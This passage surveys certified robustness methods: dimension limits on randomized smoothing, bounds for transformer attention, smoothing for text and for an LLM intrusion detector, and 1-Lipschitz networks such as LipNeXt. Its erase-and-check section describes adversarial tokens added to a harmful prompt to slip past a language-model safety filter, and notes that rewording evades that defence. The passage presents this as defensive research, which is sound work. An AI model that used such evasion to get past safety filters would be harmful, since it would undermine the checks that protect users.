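Extra computing hardly helps. Using a million times as many noisy copies would raise the largest certifiable radius to 6.4σ and lower the noise needed for a radius of 12.2 from σ = 3.2 to 1.9. It would also increase the 1,500 GPU-hours that Park and colleagues estimate for the ImageNet validation set to 1.5 billion. At σ = 1.0, the highest level that Cohen's team tried, certifying a radius of 12.2 takes about 3 × 10³⁴ copies, and the base classifier has to give the same answer on all of them. Even with unlimited computing, certifying that radius would require the classifier to give a different answer on no more than about two in 10³⁴ copies.

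### Changing the kind of noise

Cohen's team suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms as naturally as Gaussian noise suits L2. In 2020, three groups showed that the choice of distribution makes little difference for L-infinity in high dimensions.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest argument. It assumes independent, identically distributed noise with standard deviation σ on each of the d input values, and a base classifier that compares the sum of those values with a threshold. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the sum by εd. The noise partly cancels out, so it changes the sum with a standard deviation of only σ√d. For an ImageNet photograph with ε = 8/255 and σ = 1, the attack shifts the sum by 4,722, which is 12.2 times the noise's standard deviation of about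 388. For a fixed σ, the largest L-infinity radius that smoothing can certify therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

Replacing Gaussian noise with another distribution of the same σ helps little, because the sum of many independent values is close to normal. With two classes and 99% of the vote for the top one, Kumar and colleagues' bound limits the certified radius to about three times the Gaussian radius. Uniform noise does much worse than Gaussian noise, and at σ = 1 on ImageNet it can't certify a change of even a hundredth of a brightness level.

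Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They prove that if some noise protects every base classifier at a given L-infinity radius ε, its variance must grow linearly with d for at least 99% of the input values. The allowed changes form a cube whose corners lie at an L2 distance of ε√d from the centre. If shifting the input to one of these corners changed the distribution of noisy inputs noticeably, some base classifier could detect the shift and change its vote. The noise must therefore be wide in the direction of every corner, and at least d/2 of these directions are at right angles to each other.

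This theorem gives the rate of growth, but its constant is loose. For ImageNet at 8/255 and a lead of 50 percentage points, the theorem requires an average noise level of about 0.6, whereas Gaussian smoothing needs 18. Blum and colleagues still conclude that the usual method, which divides the Gaussian L2 radius by √d, is almost the best that smoothing can do for L-infinity.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the L-infinity radius must shrink at least as fast as 1/√d as the input dimension d grows, even if the noise changes from input to input. The result assumes that the vote is stable within the radius and that, for any two inputs that are far apart, some base classifier can tell their noisy copies apart. Without the second assumption, a user could choose noise so wide that every input gets the same answer. Gaussian noise achieves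 the 1/√d rate, so other distributions can improve the radius only by a constant factor.

### Larger pictures tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture stays recognisable under more noise, so these results do not mean that certificates get worse with every increase in resolution. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise. The larger image can therefore take about four times the noise, and its L2 radius grows by the same factor.

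For an L-infinity limit, this gain only cancels the loss. Averaging an ImageNet photograph with noise of σ = 3.2 over 7 × 7 blocks gives a 32 × 32 picture with σ = 0.46, the level that CIFAR-10 requires. So a limit of 8/255 is about equally hard at both resolutions, but most of the fine detail is lost, and the classifier has to sort what amounts to a noisy thumbnail into 1,000 classes. Even with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, Cohen's team certified only 22% of images at an L2 radius of 1.0, and the 8/255 limit requires a radius of 1.7.

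A user who needs this guarantee can therefore shrink the photograph first and smooth the small version. If each value in the original changes by at most 8/255, the averaged values also change by at most 8/255, so a certificate with a radius of 1.74 on the 32 × 32 picture covers every such change to the original. The base classifier can also be smaller and faster.

The theorem applies only to methods that rely solely on the classes' shares of the vote, so a certificate can avoid its limit by using more information about the base classifier. Yang and colleagues mention one such algorithm, which is about 100 times slower. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* derives a radius that also uses the base classifier's Lipschitz constant. Double-sampling smoothing, which takes a second set of votes under a different noise distribution, removes the dependence on dimension in theory.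 In practice, *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports that a better choice of noise raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4% over its baseline. This gain is useful but far from enough to certify a radius of 12.2.

### Why attention is hard to bound

Deterministic verifiers handle L-infinity limits directly, but transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU units. A transformer represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector. It passes information between tokens through attention heads, which compute three shorter vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head multiplies its query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per key. The softmax function then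 turns the scores s into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …)

The head's output is the average of the values with these weights.

A ReLU network multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, but in attention both factors depend on the input. Suppose one number in a query, q, and one in a key, k, each lie between −1 and 1. Their product forms a saddle-shaped surface, and two flat planes bound it from above:

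qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ k − q + 1

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second plane also gives −1, but the first gives 3. At the opposite corner, the first plane matches the product and the second gives 3.

Taking the smaller of the two planes, A and B, at each point gives a tighter bound, but that bound is no longer linear, and the number of cases would grow exponentially from layer to layer. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, avoid this growth by writing the smaller plane with a ReLU, as A − ReLU(A − B). A verifier can replace that ReLU with a line of any slope a between 0 and 1, which gives the bound (1 − a)A + aB, a weighted average of the two planes. Their program, BuFFeT, either picks the slope by a rule or optimises it, much as α-CROWN does.

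A single head needs many of these bounds. A head of width 128 that compares each of 4,096 tokens with itself and all earlier ones computes 8.4 million scores from about 1.1 billion products, each of which adds its own error.

Softmax loosens the bounds further if the verifier bounds each attention weight separately. Take two tokens with scores between −1 and 1, both with the value 10. The output is always 10, because the weights add up to 1. But each weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88, so separate bounds allow any output from 2.4 to 17.6.

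*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves this part exactly, giving the tightest bound possible when the verifier knows only a range for each score. Raising a token's score raises the output if the token's value is above the current average and lowers it if the value is below. The output is therefore largest when the tokens with the highest values have their maximum scores and the rest have their minimum. The method sorts the tokens by value and tries each possible dividing line, so 4,096 tokens require checking only about 4,096 candidates instead of 2^4,096. In tests on small attention models for images of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 objects, it matched or beat α-CROWN and branch and bound in much less time.

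The remaining difficulty lies in the attention scores. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proves that bounding a single attention head is NP-hard, even with only two tokens, if the query can vary and each token lies in a box. If the query is fixed, finding the worst case takes polynomial time.

Ataei also gives an exact method for a head whose tokens vary over a list of substitutes, such as synonyms. To check whether the output can exceed a number t, the program adds up e^s(v − t) over all tokens, where s is a token's score and v its value in the direction of interest. The output exceeds t exactly when this sum is positive. With the query fixed, the program can choose the worst substitute for every other token separately. With ten tokens and 20 options each, this takes about 3,600 evaluations for each t, although there are 10 trillion combinations. The method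 works for one head in the first layer. In later layers, each vector already depends on several tokens, so the program can no longer choose substitutes separately.

### How far transformer verification has got

Ataei tested a more general relaxation on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. Its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The error also shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, so halving the radius cuts the error to a quarter. No earlier transformer verifier had this guarantee. But each bound covers only one head and perturbations to that head's input vectors, so the bounds don't certify GPT-2's answer to a changed prompt.

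Liu and colleagues verify whole networks, but much smaller ones. They ran 1,400 tasks on ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. In each task, the vectors of selected words can move by a limited distance. Their method, BuFFeT, gave tighter bounds than the previous best method on most tasks but took longer to run, and they describe the field as still "at a very early stage". The two vision transformers in the annual verification contest have at most 76,000 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues.

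Memory would be a problem for current language models even if the bounds were tight. A model with eight billion parameters typically represents each token by 4,096 numbers. For a text of 4,096 tokens, each layer then outputs 16.8 million numbers, and a dense coefficient matrix between two layers takes about 1,100 TB. Convolutional networks need less memory because each output depends on only a small window of the input, whereas a token in a language model can depend on every token before it. Leaving out the later tokens only halves the memory needed.

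### Verifying a small classifier on top of a language model

A common way to avoid these problems is to leave the language model out of the proof. The contest's safeNLP benchmark does this. Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a vector, supplies the input as 30 numbers. A network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units then assigns the sentence to one of two classes. The verifier checks only this second network, which has 4,226 parameters.

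The sentences come from two sets, one of questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one of medical queries. For each sentence in the positive class, the organisers generated variants by changing characters, changing words or rephrasing the sentence, computed the variants' vectors, and drew the smallest box around them. In each of the 1,080 problems, the verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the classifier gives the positive answer everywhere in the box.

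A proof covers every point in the box, but nobody has proved that a new paraphrase's vector will fall inside it. If an attacker finds a wording whose vector lies just outside, the certificate doesn't apply. The box also contains many points that no sentence produces, and the proof fails if the classifier gives a wrong answer at any one of them. The benchmark's organisers suggest using such classifiers as filters that screen messages before they reach a larger system. This is reasonable, but the certificate then covers only the filter's decision on certain vectors, not the larger system's replies.

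### Adding noise to text

Smoothing needs no bounds on attention, but the user has to decide what noise means for text.

One option is to add Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the words. The smoothing theorem then applies unchanged and gives an L2 radius in the space of these vectors. But replacing a word moves its vector a long way. If each replacement moves it by a distance D, certifying against m replacements requires a radius of D√m. When all 100,000 noisy copies give the same prediction, certifying against one replacement requires noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.26D. Even an ideal reader choosing between the original word and one at distance D would then be wrong about 3% of the time. For 16 replacements, σ rises to 1.05D and the error to 32%. The model can still use context, but the added noise makes it harder to tell which words the user wrote.

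The other option is to change the words themselves. Suppose the program masks each word with a probability of 90%, classifies many masked copies and takes a vote. If an attacker replaces m words, the copies in which all m are masked stay the same, and these make up 0.9^m of the total. A class with a share p of the vote therefore keeps at least

p − (1 − 0.9^m)

With p = 0.99, this stays above one half for up to six replaced words. Proving that p is at least 0.99 takes 688 copies if they all agree. Masking half the words instead would not certify even one replacement, and masking 99% would certify 66.

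A classifier may recognise an angry review from a tenth of its words, but a tenth is unlikely to be enough for a contract or a line of code. The certificate also covers only word replacements. Insertions need a different argument because they shift the positions of all later words. Some versions replace words with random synonyms instead of masking them, which keeps the text readable but limits the certificate to substitutes from the synonym lists.

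### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check protects a safety filter against attackers who add tokens to a harmful prompt to disguise it. It runs the filter on the prompt and on shortened versions with up to d tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the versions checked is the original harmful prompt, so erase-and-check will reject the disguised prompt if the filter catches the original. This guarantee is deterministic and involves no noise.

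The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, the counts are:

| Tokens added, at most | At the end | In one block anywhere | Scattered anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 101 | 101 |
| 3 | 4 | 298 | 166,751 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,811 | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Protection against added endings is cheap enough for every query, but protection against 20 scattered tokens is impossible.

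More checks also cause more false alarms, because a harmless prompt passes only if all its shortened versions do. If the filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, independently, it would reject 2% of harmless prompts with 21 checks and 84% with 1,811. Errors on similar texts are not independent, so the real figures would be lower. The method also does not protect against an attacker who rewords the harmful request instead of adding to it.

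### Memory for a thousand copies of a prompt

A language model usually stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it writes an answer. For a model with eight billion parameters, 32 layers and eight key-value heads of width 128, each token takes

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last 2 is the size in bytes of a 16-bit number. A copy of 4,096 tokens takes about 0.5 GB, so 1,000 simultaneous copies need about 500 GB, plus 16 GB for the weights. A card with 97 GB could hold around 150 copies at a time, so it would need seven batches.

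Two measures can reduce this memory. If the answer is a single token, the program can discard each layer's keys and values once it has finished computing that layer, which leaves 17 MB per copy. If the prompt starts with fixed instructions that the attacker can't change, all copies can share the keys and values for those instructions. With 3,500 fixed tokens followed by 596 noisy ones, 1,000 copies need about 78 GB plus 0.5 GB for the shared part. Sharing works only if the noise comes after the fixed tokens, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it.

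The running time is harder to reduce. One pass over 4,096 tokens takes about 66 trillion arithmetic operations. On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion a second, 1,000 copies take almost three minutes and 100,000 take four and a half hours.

### Certifying an intrusion detector with 200 copies

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, smoothed two language models of this size, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models read a description of network traffic and name the type of attack, if any. Li added noise only to the 14 to 27 numerical features, such as packet counts, that an attacker controls directly, before the program writes them into the prompt.

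Training on noisy examples mattered most. Without it, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.05 was between 14% and 57% on the first two datasets. With two noisy copies of each training example, it rose to between 68% and 100%. On a third dataset, certified accuracy was 4% and 10% with two copies, but 76% and 69% with four.

Li limited each input to 200 noisy copies because each copy requires a run of the language model. Using 1,000 copies instead changed certified accuracy by 0 to 4.1 percentage points, with an average of 1.2. The largest change was five of 120 test inputs. But this comparison used a radius of 0.05 with σ = 0.25, and a class needs a probability of only 58% under the noise to reach that radius. With 200 copies, no input could be certified at a radius of 0.5, because the largest radius they can certify is 0.456. The median certified radius equaled this maximum in three of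 the four combinations of model and dataset in the main experiment, so the number of copies limited the radius for at least half of the certified inputs in those three.

Certifying 120 to 168 inputs at three noise levels took one to two hours on one GPU. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies of each input, the same job would take roughly 19 to 38 days.

The dimension limit hardly matters here, because the attacker controls so few features. Covering an L-infinity change of 0.05 takes an L2 radius of 0.19 for 14 features and 0.26 for 27. At these larger radii, certified accuracy was between 55% and 100%, including the third dataset with four noisy copies.

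However, some of the features are yes-or-no flags, and switching one changes its value by 1.0. This is more than twice the largest radius that 200 copies can certify at σ = 0.25, so the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who switches even one flag. Replacing a word causes the same problem.

### What a certificate could mean for open-ended text

All these methods certify a choice between a few classes. For a model that writes free text, the direct equivalent would guarantee a reply with the same wording for every allowed variant of the prompt. This is too strict, because two replies with different wording can be equally good. It can also be wrong to require the same reply, because the answer often should change when a user changes "safe" to "unsafe" in a question. Someone would have to specify which word changes preserve the meaning before a certificate could cover them.

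Smoothing could in principle certify an exact reply one token at a time. At each step, the program would run the model on many noisy copies of the prompt and choose the most common next token. If every choice is certified, the reply stays the same for any change to the prompt within the smallest certified radius. A 500-token reply with 1,000 copies per step requires 500,000 next-token predictions. If each step had a 99% chance of being certified, independently of the others, only 0.7% of such replies would be certified in full.

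A more practical approach uses a second model to judge whether each reply is acceptable. The language model and the judge together form the base classifier, and the vote is over two classes. The certificate guarantees that the majority verdict stays the same within the certified radius, but not that any single reply is acceptable. Even if 90% of the replies to the original prompt are acceptable, a perturbation within that radius can bring the share close to one half. The judge's verdict can also be wrong.

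The largest current language models have a trillion parameters or more, far beyond anything that verifiers have handled:

| Certified object | Kind of guarantee | Parameters | Size of a trillion-parameter model in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP classifier | Deterministic, for a box of sentence vectors | 4,226 | 240 million times |
| One attention head of GPT-2 small | Deterministic, for the head's output only | about 197,000 | 5 million times |
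| Li's intrusion detectors | Probabilistic, for noise on numerical features | 8 billion | 125 times |

Smoothing still works at that size. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take 2 TB at 16 bits and need 21 cards with 97 GB each, which the operator of such a model already has. With 1,000 copies of the input, though, each certified classification would take as much computing time on those cards as 1,000 ordinary ones.

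## Building networks whose certificate costs one forward pass

Smoothing requires extra computation to certify every query, whereas a network with a built-in Lipschitz constant requires it mainly during training. Most networks of this kind have been small, but in 2026 one reached two billion parameters.

### From a lead to a radius

Suppose the list of a classifier's scores, one for each class, has a Lipschitz constant of L in the L2 norm. A perturbation of size r then changes the list by an L2 distance of at most L·r. The winner loses its lead fastest if its own score falls by some amount t while a rival's score rises by t. The lead shrinks by 2t, and the list of scores moves by √(t² + t²) = √2·t. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2 times the distance that the scores move, or √2·L·r in total. The prediction can't change until this loss equals the lead, so the certified radius is

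R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L)

The loss has the same limit for every rival, so checking the runner-up is enough.

On the CIFAR-10 picture that Brau and colleagues used to compare two networks, the 1-Lipschitz network has a lead of only 0.34, which corresponds to its radius of 0.24. The ordinary ResNet-56 lost its lead of 10.2 within a distance of 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 103.

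Dividing all the scores by ten also divides the Lipschitz constant L by ten and leaves the certified radius unchanged. Designers therefore usually fix L at 1 and train the network to produce a large gap between the top score and the runner-up's. One method adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·r, where r is the radius the user wants. An image is certified at that radius exactly when the artificial class doesn't have the highest score, so training the network for accuracy with the extra class also trains it to produce certifiable predictions.

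### Why ordinary networks get no useful radius

Lipschitz constants multiply from layer to layer. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so its constant is 1. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input. In a network with 20 layers of norm 1.5, the product is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. A lead of 10 then gives a radius of only 0.002, half a brightness level on a single colour value.

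The true constant can be far smaller than the product. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave both numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is over a million and the true constant is still 1. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard and that even a tight upper limit is difficult to find.

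A better estimate helps only if the network is robust. No method can certify the ResNet-56 beyond 0.07 on that picture, because a perturbation of that size changes its prediction.

### Layers that preserve distances

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without stretching or shrinking it, so the distance between any two inputs stays the same. Its norm is 1, and the product of the norms of 20 or 200 orthogonal layers is still 1.

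Dividing every weight matrix by its norm would also keep the product at 1, but it shrinks most differences between inputs. If the difference between two classes keeps 80% of its size at each layer, only about 1% is left after 20 layers, so the leads shrink too.

The activation function can also lose information, as a ReLU does by turning every negative sum into zero. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MinMax, which takes two values and outputs the larger one first. This reorders the values without shrinking them.

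### What orthogonality cost earlier designs

An ordinary training step changes each weight separately, and the resulting matrix is almost never orthogonal. An early remedy added a penalty for departing from orthogonality, but this makes the matrix only nearly orthogonal and gives no strict limit on L. Most later designs train a matrix θ without constraints and compute an orthogonal matrix from it. The table uses A = θ − θᵀ, where θᵀ is θ with rows and columns swapped.

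| Technique | What it computes | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | Many matrix multiplications |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | A matrix inversion |
| Fourier-based convolution | A separate orthogonal matrix for each spatial frequency | A Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, with complex numbers |
| Power iteration | An estimate of each layer's norm, which training then keeps small | Repeated multiplications by the weights |

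The exponential works because swapping A's rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. In two dimensions, A has only one free number, t, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle t.

The program repeats these calculations in every forward pass of training and computes gradients through them in every backward pass. After training, it can usually store the finished matrix. Brau and colleagues point out that one well-known design based on the exponential can't do this for convolutions. It applies the series to each input, so every later prediction is slower too. Fourier-based layers also still compute their transforms after training. *Orthogonium* (2026) collects many of these layers in an open library for PyTorch, which saves users from implementing them but doesn't remove the extra computation.

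### LipNeXt's rotations and shifts

The network in *LipNeXt*, published in January 2026, has the same name as the paper and avoids most of this work. It starts with orthogonal matrices and turns each training step into a small rotation:

X_new = X · exp(Δ)

The program computes Δ from the gradient and gives it the same form as A above, so exp(Δ) is orthogonal. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so X_new needs no correction.

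Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would be slow, but large models train with small learning rates, around 0.001, so Δ is usually small and the first few terms of the series are enough. If the size of Δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is below 0.05, LipNeXt stops after Δ²/2. The first term it leaves out has a size of at most about 0.00002. LipNeXt adds one more term for sizes up to 0.25, two more for sizes up to 1, and computes the full exponential for anything larger. The earlier designs can't use this shortcut because they take the exponential of the weights themselves, which needn't be small.

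The small errors still add up, so after each pass through the training data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Every few steps, it also returns each matrix to an earlier value and reapplies half of the movement since then, which steadies training. Leaving out either measure lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 by just under one percentage point.

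Convolutions need a different solution. A filter that averages neighbouring pixels turns the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros, so the network can no longer distinguish that pattern from a blank area. *LipNeXt* proves that, when the picture wraps around at its edges, a filter acting on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture and, if the weight is −1, reverses the sign of every pixel.

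LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of filters. In each block, it moves a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions and leaves the rest in place. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after, so information spreads further across the image with every block. Without shifts, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%, possibly because the network then loses information about position.

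### Results on ImageNet

The training times below are for one machine with eight H100 GPUs, and an epoch is one pass through the training images. Each pair of percentages gives ordinary accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
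| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | not reported | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

LiResNet relies on power iteration and BRONet on Fourier-based convolutions. The smaller LipNeXt has almost 12 times as many parameters as BRONet but takes less time per epoch, partly because it trains reliably with 16-bit numbers, whereas LiResNet sometimes overflowed and needed 32 bits. At 17.8 minutes per epoch, 100 epochs of the larger LipNeXt would take about 30 hours.

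Certified accuracy rises less than one might expect from the growth in network size. At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt is only half a percentage point ahead of the BRONet trained with extra images from a diffusion model. That radius is also small, since a change of that size spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph alters each colour value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. Each of the two radii requires a separately trained network, and the one for radius 1 is 16 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images.

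A scaling test on 400 of the 1,000 classes measured certified accuracy at radius 1. With 32 layers, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the width grew from 1,024 to 4,096. Each doubling of the parameters added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048, accuracy rose from 22.4% with eight layers to 26.9% with 64, then fell to 26.8% with 128.

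On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1. If every further doubling added the same, reaching 50% would take 21 more doublings, or a network two million times as large, so size alone is unlikely to be enough.

### The comparison with smoothing

Smoothing certifies many more ImageNet images at radius 1. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a network that removes the noise and classifies the image in one step. They timed it and the original smoothing method on one A800 GPU. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) put a diffusion model in front of the classifier and trained the classifier on the cases where the diffusion model's errors in estimating the noise are most harmful.

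| Method | Certified at radius 1 | Copies per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 22.4% | 1, without noise | one forward pass |
| Original smoothing | 37% | 100,000 | 80 seconds |
| Lei and colleagues, smaller model | 45.2% | 10,000 | 6 seconds |
| Lei and colleagues, deeper model | 51.2% | 100,000 | 101 seconds |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 64% | 10,000 | not reported |

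Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so the margin of error on the 64% is about nine points. Even the lower end of that range is more than twice LipNeXt's figure. Their classifier also classified 79% of unperturbed images correctly, against 41.0% for LipNeXt.

Extra training data can't explain the whole gap. Some of the best smoothing results do use classifiers trained on more data. The one in *DensePure* (2022) learned from ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs, before training on the usual 1,000 classes. But Lei and colleagues trained on ordinary ImageNet and still certified more than twice as many images as LipNeXt.

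LipNeXt needs much less computation than smoothing. It certifies all 50,000 validation images in 50,000 forward passes, half as many as the usual smoothing procedure needs for a single image. A pass through two billion parameters is slower than one through ResNet-50, but not by nearly enough to cancel that difference. A system that has to certify every frame of a video may have no choice but to use this kind of network.

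The guarantee is also deterministic. *LipNeXt* argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. This objection is weaker than the one about computing time, because the number of copies smoothing needs grows only slowly as the permitted error probability falls.

Other work tries to reduce the computation that smoothing itself requires. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method 9 to 12 times as fast as diffusion-based smoothing, but the diffusion-based methods still certified more ImageNet images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy runs with a single run. They treat the network as approximately linear around the image, calculate how noise would spread through that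 approximation, and sample from the resulting distribution of class probabilities.

Lin and colleagues' confidence bound covers only the random draws from the approximate distribution, although they present the result as a formal guarantee. If the real network is nonlinear within the range of the noise, the true vote can differ from the estimate, and the bound doesn't account for that error. The radius is therefore not equivalent to one from ordinary smoothing or from a known Lipschitz constant.

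### Is the accuracy loss unavoidable?

The main objection to 1-Lipschitz networks is their low accuracy. In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues reply that the Lipschitz constraint doesn't by itself rule out an accurate network. With suitable layers, 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. However, the proofs cover only networks with a single output, whereas a classifier has one output per class. They also don't show that training will find the right network.

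More training images help. Brau and colleagues cite a study of CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. When LipNeXt was trained on only the original CIFAR-10 images, its certified accuracy fell once the network grew beyond a certain size. With generated images added, a version with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255. The ImageNet versions used no generated images, so they may have room to improve. The tutorial warns, though, that this approach probably can't scale indefinitely.

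### Other distances and existing networks

Orthogonal layers give an L2 certificate, but many applications need a certificate in a different norm. The theorem also holds for L-infinity, with 2 in place of √2. Keeping L small is harder there, because orthogonal matrices preserve only L2 distances. In L-infinity, a layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. For an orthogonal matrix of width 4,096, that sum can reach 64, and multiplying such factors over 32 layers gives a bound on L too large to be useful.

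Brau and colleagues reply that the derivation doesn't require images or a particular norm. They point to a text classifier whose designers bounded each layer's constant in terms of edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. One forward pass then certifies the prediction against a number of edits. Each new distance needs its own layers and bounds, so a user can't convert a finished L2 network to another distance.

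Having to train a new network is a serious drawback for anyone who already has a good classifier. Smoothing can keep that classifier and add a denoiser. The tutorial shows that the two approaches are closely related. If p is a class's share of the vote under noise of standard deviation σ, then Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. The difference between two such scores therefore changes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, which gives the smoothing radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Smoothing thus gives any trained network scores with a known Lipschitz bound, but the program can only estimate those scores by sampling.

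### When the constant is wrong

A certificate that divides by L is false if the program underestimates L. Power iteration approaches a matrix's norm from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Methods that approach it from above avoid this problem. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in a widely used program that let a digit classifier receive certificates at an L2 radius of 1.58 for 98.42% of test images, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

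LipNeXt is trained in 16-bit numbers, and rounding can leave its matrices slightly off orthogonal. If each of 32 layers stretched its input by 0.4%, the Lipschitz bound L would be 1.14 instead of 1, and a reported radius of 1.0 would really be 0.88. An operator can check the finished weights by computing each matrix's norm in 64-bit numbers and dividing the reported radius by the product of these norms. Rounding during the forward pass needs a separate allowance.

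### Attention has no global constant

Kim and colleagues proved that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant at all. Their argument works even if each token is a single number. Take three tokens with the values 0, s and −s, and let each token's query, key and value equal that number. The first token's query is 0, so it gives all three tokens the same weight and its output is 0. If its value rises slightly, the weights tilt towards s and away from −s, and the output changes at a rate of

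(1 + 2s²)/3

The rate is 67 for s = 10 and about 6,700 for s = 100. Since s can be any size, no constant covers every case.

Limiting the size of the inputs makes attention's Lipschitz constant finite. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that it then grows at most with the square root of the number of tokens, up to a constant factor, and that it does grow this fast at realistic lengths. For 4,096 tokens, even without the constant factor, the bound is 64 per layer, which multiplies to about 10⁵⁸ over 32 layers.

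Changing the attention formula only partly helps. Kim and colleagues replace the product of query and key with the squared distance between them. This version has a global Lipschitz constant, but their upper bound on it still grows with the length of the text. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes LipsFormer, which replaces every part of the transformer that has no finite constant. The design in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) has a constant of 1 for changes to the query with the context fixed. For changes to the context, which an attacker may also control, it guarantees only that the constant is finite.

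Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how much performance a language model loses when its Lipschitz constant is kept small. An ordinary transformer adds each block's output to its input, so even a block with a constant of 1 can double the network's overall constant. The researchers replaced this sum with a weighted average, scaled down the attention scores, and limited the weight norms throughout training. Their models had 145 million parameters and predicted the next token of internet text.

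| Proven upper limit on L | Tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary model) | 39.4% |

The model with a limit of 10²⁶⁴ also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. Its true constant is probably far smaller than that limit. Newhouse and colleagues observed a largest internal value of 160 in it, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. But a certificate can use only the proven limit, and dividing any realistic lead by 10²⁶⁴ gives a certified radius of practically zero.

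Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they note that Lipschitz transformers have so far been more useful for stabilising training than for certification. LipNeXt avoids the problem by leaving out attention. Its shifts move information by one position per block, so if it were applied to text, a token could be affected only by tokens up to 32 positions away after 32 blocks. Longer shifts would preserve distances just as well, but the designer has to fix them in advance, whereas attention selects the relevant tokens for each text.
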